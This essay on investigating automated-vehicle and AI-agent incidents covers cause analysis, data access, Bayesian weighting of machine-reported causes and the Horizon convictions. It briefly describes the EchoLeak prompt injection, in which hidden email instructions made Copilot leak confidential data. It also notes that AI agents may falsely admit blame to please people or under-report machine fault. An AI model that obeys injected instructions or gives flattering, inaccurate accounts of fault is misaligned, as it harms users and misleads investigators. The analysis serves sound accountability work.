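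A second team can test the final judgement if it works from the raw evidence and writes its findings before reading the first team's. Two teams that use the same manual and the same data decoded by the maker will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would prove little. The test is stronger if the teams have different training, for example if the first consists of software engineers and the second of specialists in human attention. Using a second team roughly doubles the cost of the analysis, which limits the method to serious or disputed accidents.

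An easier test is to swap the human and the machine in the case file. In the swapped version of the crash at dusk, a human driver sees the pedestrian but hesitates for 1.5 seconds, while an automated monitor that should have intervened is busy with another task. A colleague who has not seen the original then decides what the main causes were. If the colleague names the driver's hesitation first, but the original investigator put the filter's identical delay last, the original finding may have depended on whether the delay was a human's or a machine's.

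Like the two-role tests of language models, the swap cannot show which judgement is wrong. The difference may also be justified, for example because a person cannot help hesitating, whereas a company chose the filter's delay. Some facts, such as a driver's tiredness or a software update, have no counterpart on the other side. The swap is most useful for causal findings, where changing the label should matter least, and for making investigators state their reasons.

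### Black boxes and inspectors

Individual investigators can do little if the evidence does not exist or the law does not let them see it. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that every robot and autonomous system should continuously record its sensor data and relevant internal states, as an aircraft's flight data recorder does for a plane. Investigators could then find out how and why a robot had caused an accident.

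Unlike most car recorders, such a device would provide the perception column of the timeline. But someone would still have to decide which internal states are relevant, and if the maker decides, the recorder could have the same gaps as the maker's log. A modern driving system also produces far more data than a flight recorder was built to hold, so the recorder would have to store summaries. The software that writes those summaries may share the errors of the software that drives.

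Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* addresses access to evidence. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* proposes that civil servants investigate incidents independently of government, modelled on the country's air, marine and rail investigators. They could compel people to hand over evidence, but only as a last resort. They could examine near misses as well as collisions, whether or not they suspected the automated vehicle was at fault. Their recommendations would not be binding.

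A separate regulator would handle penalties, and a "data-sharing firewall" would stop it from obtaining the inspectors' evidence. The firewall is meant to protect the no-blame purpose of the investigations, and it gives engineers and drivers less reason to fear speaking openly. However, two bodies may have to collect the same evidence, and the regulator may never learn of something damaging that a witness told the inspectors.

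These inspectors did not yet exist in late 2026. In June, the section of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* on their purpose was still not in force. That month's consultation on safety principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), treated the wider framework as still being developed, and GreenFleet's *Call for evidence to shape self-driving vehicle framework* reported that another consultation would follow in the second half of the year. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reported that when MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November, the transport minister still described the monitoring of vehicles in use as something to come.

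The plans also have two gaps. First, the inspectors' remit covers incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles, so they could not investigate the crash at dusk, in which the only car was at Level 2. Second, a ministerial statement of December 2025, published by the UK Parliament, says that to determine liability, insurers will need timestamps showing whether the system was active. Those timestamps are control data, so for the crash at dusk they would show that the system was off at impact but would not show anything about the filter.

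AI agents have no comparable body of inspectors. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent". Public databases draw mainly on news articles and voluntary reports, which seldom contain logs. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public documents describe the attack but do not reveal whether Copilot mistook the instructions for its user's or recognised them as hostile and followed them anyway. These two failures might need different fixes.

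Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports contain the model version, a description of the tools and a redacted log. Developers would keep the complete logs, records of changes to the system and details of how the agent used each tool, and give them to investigators on request. After a severe incident, investigators might also get supervised access to the model itself. Without regulation, all of this depends on the goodwill of the developer, who is often one of the parties under suspicion.

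### Privacy, secrecy and the maker's tools

More complete records would also expose more about people who have done nothing wrong. A car that records its cabin and surroundings all day captures its passengers' conversations and passers-by, and an agent's log may contain medical questions, passwords or a customer list. A zero-retention agreement protects a customer from this but makes many investigations impossible. A reasonable compromise is to keep full records briefly, extend the period after an incident, and let investigators see only the relevant minutes. But it is hard to decide in advance how much is enough, since the glance at the screen came nine seconds before impact and the agent's note about the folder came three months before the deletion.

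Makers have good reason to protect their software from competitors, but secrecy can also hide a fault. Investigators can examine the code on the company's premises or run it on inputs they choose, and publish only the results. The British department still expects obstacles, and has asked for advice on proprietary software, encryption keys and evidence held abroad.

The hardest problem is that investigators depend on the manufacturer's tools. At Williston, Tesla supplied 53 kinds of signal covering 42 hours, but only Tesla's software could retrieve and interpret them. The NTSB concluded that nobody could analyse or verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement. It recommended that the US Department of Transportation define what the records must contain, including whether the driver or the system was in control.

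Until such standards exist, investigators can at least test the maker's decoding. They can fit an identical car with their own instruments, drive it through a planned series of turns, stops and overrides, and give the maker the resulting file to decode without saying what they did. If the decoded log matches the instruments, the investigators have some reason to trust the decoded crash file. If it omits a brief tap on the brake or shows an override half a second late, they have found an error they can correct for. The test cannot show whether the maker has left out a signal the investigators don't know about, so they should also ask for a complete list of what the car records and have an engineer confirm it in a signed statement.

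## How much weight a machine-reported cause deserves

Even with a well-decoded log, an investigator may have only the machine's or its maker's account of what caused an accident. A log might list "driver override" as the reason for a disengagement, or an AI agent might write that the user's instruction was unclear. The investigator can treat such a report like a witness's testimony, as evidence whose value depends on how often the source reports that cause when it is wrong.

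### A worked example

Suppose the machine is the main cause of 30% of accidents of a certain kind, and the human of the other 70%. After each accident, the system lists one of them as the cause. When the human was the cause, it lists "human" 95% of the time. When the machine was the cause, it still lists "human" 60% of the time, so it understates how often the machine is to blame. With these invented figures, 1,000 accidents would produce the following reports.

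| Actual main cause | Reports of "human" | Reports of "machine" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Machine | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Total | 845 | 155 | 1,000 |

The machine caused 180 (about 21%) of the 845 accidents for which the system listed "human" as the cause, and 120 (about 77%) of the 155 for which it listed "machine".

Bayes' rule gives the same results without a table. If M means that the machine was the main cause, H that the human was, and r is the report, then

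P(M | r) = P(r | M) × P(M) / [P(r | M) × P(M) + P(r | H) × P(H)]

When the system reports "human", the probability that the machine was the cause is (0.60 × 0.30) / (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.70) = 0.18/0.845, or about 21%. An unbiased system would be wrong equally often in both directions. If this system reported "human" in only 5% of machine-caused accidents instead of 60%, matching its 5% error rate for human-caused ones, that probability would fall to about 2%.

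A civil court usually decides by what is more likely than not, so it might accept the biased report, which is right about 79% of the time when it lists "human". A criminal court should not convict anyone on that report alone, because about one in five people blamed this way would be the wrong culprit.

The result also depends on the starting figure. If machines caused 60% of these accidents instead of 30%, the same report of "human" would leave a 49% chance that the machine was the cause. The example also assumes that every accident has one main cause, which was not true of the crash at dusk. In such a case, an investigator could apply the rule to a narrower claim, such as whether the software had identified the pedestrian before the driver looked up.

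### Admissions and denials

In the example, a report of "machine" raises the chance that the machine was the cause from 30% to 77%, while a report of "human" lowers it only from 30% to 21%. The biased system reports "machine" eight times as often when the machine was the cause as when a human was (40% against 5%). It reports "human" only about 1.6 times as often when a human was the cause as when the machine was (95% against 60%). An admission can therefore be stronger evidence than a denial from the same source. American courts admit some out-of-court statements for a similar reason, because people seldom say things against their own interests unless they believe them.

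A machine's admission of fault is strong evidence only if false admissions are rare. A system trained to please its users may admit to things it did not do, and some AI agents seem to accept too much blame when the other party is a person. Suppose an agent lists "machine" after 40% of the accidents that humans caused and 40% of those that machines caused. Its reports would be useless as evidence, because the chance that a machine was at fault would stay at 30% whichever answer it gave. An investigator could test for this by asking the agent about planted failures that it certainly did not cause.

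An admission also deserves little weight unless it goes against the interests of whoever makes it. A company that blames a software glitch to protect its managers gives up little, so its admission is weak evidence that the managers did nothing wrong.

### Several reports from one source

After the crash at dusk, the car's log, the company's report to NHTSA and a press statement might all identify the driver as the main cause. If these were three independent reports with the error rates in the example, they would reduce the chance that the machine was the main cause to about 10%. But if company staff took the NHTSA report and the press statement from the log, the chance would still be 21%, because both would repeat any error in the log. They would add information only if the staff had checked the log against other evidence, such as video.

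To judge whether two sources are independent, an investigator can ask what single mistake would make both wrong, such as an error by an engineer who briefed the lawyers and the press office.

One independent source can outweigh many copies of the same report. Suppose an analyst who has seen only the street video concludes that the machine was the main cause, and such analyses are wrong 5% of the time, whether the main cause was the human or the machine. The analyst's conclusion would raise the chance that the machine was the main cause from 21%, given only the biased report of "human", to about 84%.

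### Measuring the error rate

The error rates in the example are guesses. To measure the actual rates, researchers would need a set of accidents whose causes investigators had established without relying on the machine's report. The researchers could then count how often the report was wrong, separately for accidents caused by machines and by humans. Overall accuracy is not enough, because in the example a system that listed "human" after every accident would be right 70% of the time, even though its reports would contain no information about the cause.

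Even a small study could help. If the system listed "human" after 30 of 50 accidents that machines had caused, the estimated error rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. With the other figures unchanged, a report of "human" would leave a 17% to 25% chance that the machine was the cause. That range is narrow enough to show that investigators should not treat the report as conclusive.

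A fair sample of accidents for checking the system's reports would be hard to find. Accidents with an established cause tend to be severe or well filmed, and the reports may be less accurate for other accidents. A software update could also change the error rate. Researchers could avoid some of these problems by planting faults in test vehicles, but the system may identify a planted fault more easily than one its designers did not anticipate.

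### The Post Office Horizon convictions

For years, British courts accepted reports from Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, without any such measurement. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, entered transactions, and Horizon calculated how much money each branch should have. If a branch had less, Horizon showed a shortfall, which the Post Office often treated as a sign of theft or false accounting.

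*Technology in disputes* (Mayer Brown, 2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. Some went to prison, and others lost their homes or families. At least seven people died by suicide, according to *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026). Courts later overturned some convictions, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

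People at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about some of Horizon's bugs. In autumn 2010, staff from both organisations discussed one that could make a branch's accounts seem to balance when they did not. Nobody told the defence of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster whose trial began soon afterwards. She went to prison while eight weeks pregnant. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that Fujitsu had an office for altering branch balances and amending the program (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Lord Beamish contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, 2026). In 2019, the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times.

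A shortfall on the Horizon screen could mean theft, a mistake at the counter or a bug. Horizon showed the same kind of figure in each case, so the figure alone was almost no help in deciding between them. Because the shortfalls at different branches all came from one system, hundreds of them did not amount to hundreds of separate pieces of evidence against subpostmasters in general.

The number of convictions was a warning. Mayer Brown counts only 90 in the 11 years before 1999, most of them after Horizon came into use in 1996. The yearly average then rose about sevenfold. A fault in the new system was an obvious alternative to a rise in dishonesty, though a better accounting system might also have caught more thieves, and the Post Office might have prosecuted more readily.

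### How the presumption shifted the burden

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that after a 1999 Act repealed this requirement, the courts applied a common-law presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Post Office had supported the repeal, according to Computer Weekly.

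Under the presumption, a subpostmaster who blamed Horizon had to produce evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that subpostmasters also lacked the computing and accounting skills to find faults themselves. In the worked example's terms, courts began by treating the chance of a machine error as close to zero, and the people best able to correct that figure were on the side opposing the subpostmaster.

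People disagree about how much of the injustice the presumption caused. Lord Arbuthnot described Misra's imprisonment as a consequence of the repeal. The government instead blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argued that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court, as DIGIT reports. Section 69 did not fully protect defendants. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the Lords that the Post Office had prosecuted a Northumberland postmistress in 1998, when the section was still in force. A witness who knew little about Horizon's faults could have honestly told a court that the system was working.

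The comparison between Horizon and accident investigations has limits. A collision leaves wreckage, injuries and perhaps video, whereas in many branches Horizon's figures were the main sign that any money was missing. Horizon also produced false figures, while the crash logs that mislead investigators are often accurate but incomplete.

A driver accused on the basis of a manufacturer's log may be in a similar position to a subpostmaster prosecuted by the Post Office. The company has the log, knows about earlier faults and benefits if the driver takes the blame. The driver may be unable to test the company's evidence. Investigators should therefore ask for the manufacturer's list of known faults, any similar complaints, and a record of who could alter the data, along with the log itself. The Post Office cases were unusual because the organisation relying on the computer was often also the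 prosecutor. After a car crash, a public prosecutor normally decides whether to bring charges and can demand these records first.

### Reform in England and Wales

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. When the Lords debated it in February 2026, the minister, Baroness Levitt, said the government was still considering the replies. An amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill would have brought back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Ministers in two successive governments had resisted such changes because almost every criminal case now uses computer evidence and requiring proof each time could delay the courts. Baroness Kidron replied that such wide use was a reason for more scrutiny.

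In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a compromise amendment that would end the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot cited the minister's own account of stricter rules abroad, in which France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. Parallel Parliament records that Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to act through court rules and guidance to prosecutors instead.

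On 1 May 2026, the committee that writes those rules approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) describes the amendments as promoting compliance with existing laws on hearsay and machine evidence. The committee also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. It signed new rules in June, but the minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) do not mention the computer amendments. By late 2026, there was no public sign that the presumption had ended. Lord Arbuthnot had pointed out in March that changing the court rules would not remove the presumption.

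A choice between section 69 and the presumption may also be too narrow for AI. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, argue that both are outdated for systems whose outputs are probabilities. A system that correctly identifies objects 95% of the time can work as designed and still misidentify the object that matters in a trial. Proof that it was "working properly" would not give the court its error rate.

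### American proposals on machine-generated evidence

US federal rules require expert testimony to be reliable, but this requirement may not apply to an AI system's output if no expert presents it. A witness could run a program and read out the result without knowing how the program works. Rules on authenticity do not solve this problem, because a file can be authentic and still contain a wrong answer.

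The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts rule changes for the federal courts, proposed Rule 707 to deal with this. Under its revised draft, a party offering such AI output would have to show that it was based on sufficient data and produced by reliable methods that fit the facts of the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system. In exceptional cases, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests and studies showing a low error rate.

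Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent bodies have evaluated it, which records it keeps or deletes, and whether the other side has enough information to challenge it. These questions would have helped a subpostmaster. The note also suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it, since lawyers cannot cross-examine a machine.

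Rule 707 covers only AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, so it would probably not affect a simple reading from a car's recorder, such as whether the brake was on. It would be more likely to apply to an AI system's conclusion that the driver caused the crash.

In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Some commentators had argued that there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version would take more than three years to come into effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by the autumn officials were "inching toward mothballing"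 the project.

### The risk of trusting records too little

Courts can also make the opposite mistake and reject a sound record. In the worked example, 665 of the biased system's 845 reports of "human" are correct. With an unbiased system, 665 of 680 would be correct, and a court that ignored them all could free many people who had caused harm. Lord Arbuthnot expects defence lawyers to cite Horizon whenever the prosecution relies on a computer. Any computer can be wrong, but a driver who held the accelerator down can argue this just as well as an innocent driver can.

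A driver can sincerely remember braking even though the car's data show a foot on the accelerator, as happened in many of the old sudden-acceleration cases. In Katy, the recorded override outweighed the driver's first account that the car was driving itself. Good records can also protect people, for instance by showing that a driver braked and the car did not respond.

Deepfakes have made it more tempting to distrust recordings in general. In its guidance, the Canadian Judicial Council warns judges about fake evidence that passes as genuine and about the "liar's dividend", in which someone dismisses genuine evidence as fake. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, by the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026), describes an Ontario case in which the court accepted that deepfakes exist but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

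The American committee has drafted a similar approach, in which a party who called a recording a deepfake would first have to produce evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. This is reasonable for video that both sides can examine. But when only its maker can decode a log, a driver who disputes it could, like the subpostmasters, be unable to produce the required evidence unless the court first gave the driver access to the data and the tools.

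### When a record deserves more trust than a witness

A machine record deserves more trust than a witness about a particular fact under these conditions:

- The system measured that fact directly, such as the pressure in the brakes, and did not infer it from something else.
- It made the entry automatically at the time, before anyone had a reason to change the account.
- Tests in similar conditions have shown how often the entry is wrong in each direction, and the maker has disclosed known faults.
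- Nobody with an interest in the outcome could have altered or selectively deleted the data without leaving a trace.
- The person whom the record implicates has had a fair chance to test it.
- At least one independent source, such as street video, agrees with the record where the two overlap.

Few records will meet all of these conditions, and a failure matters more for some facts than for others. A half-second error in a log is harmless to an investigator checking whether the system was on during the journey, but it could reverse the answer to whether the car or the driver reacted first.

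Witnesses also have weaknesses that a record may avoid. A frightened driver is a poor judge of whether a glance lasted two seconds or eight, and may have a strong reason to report the shorter time. But in the crash at dusk, an investigator who relied on a well-tested log for when the wheel turned would still need the driver to explain why they turned it.
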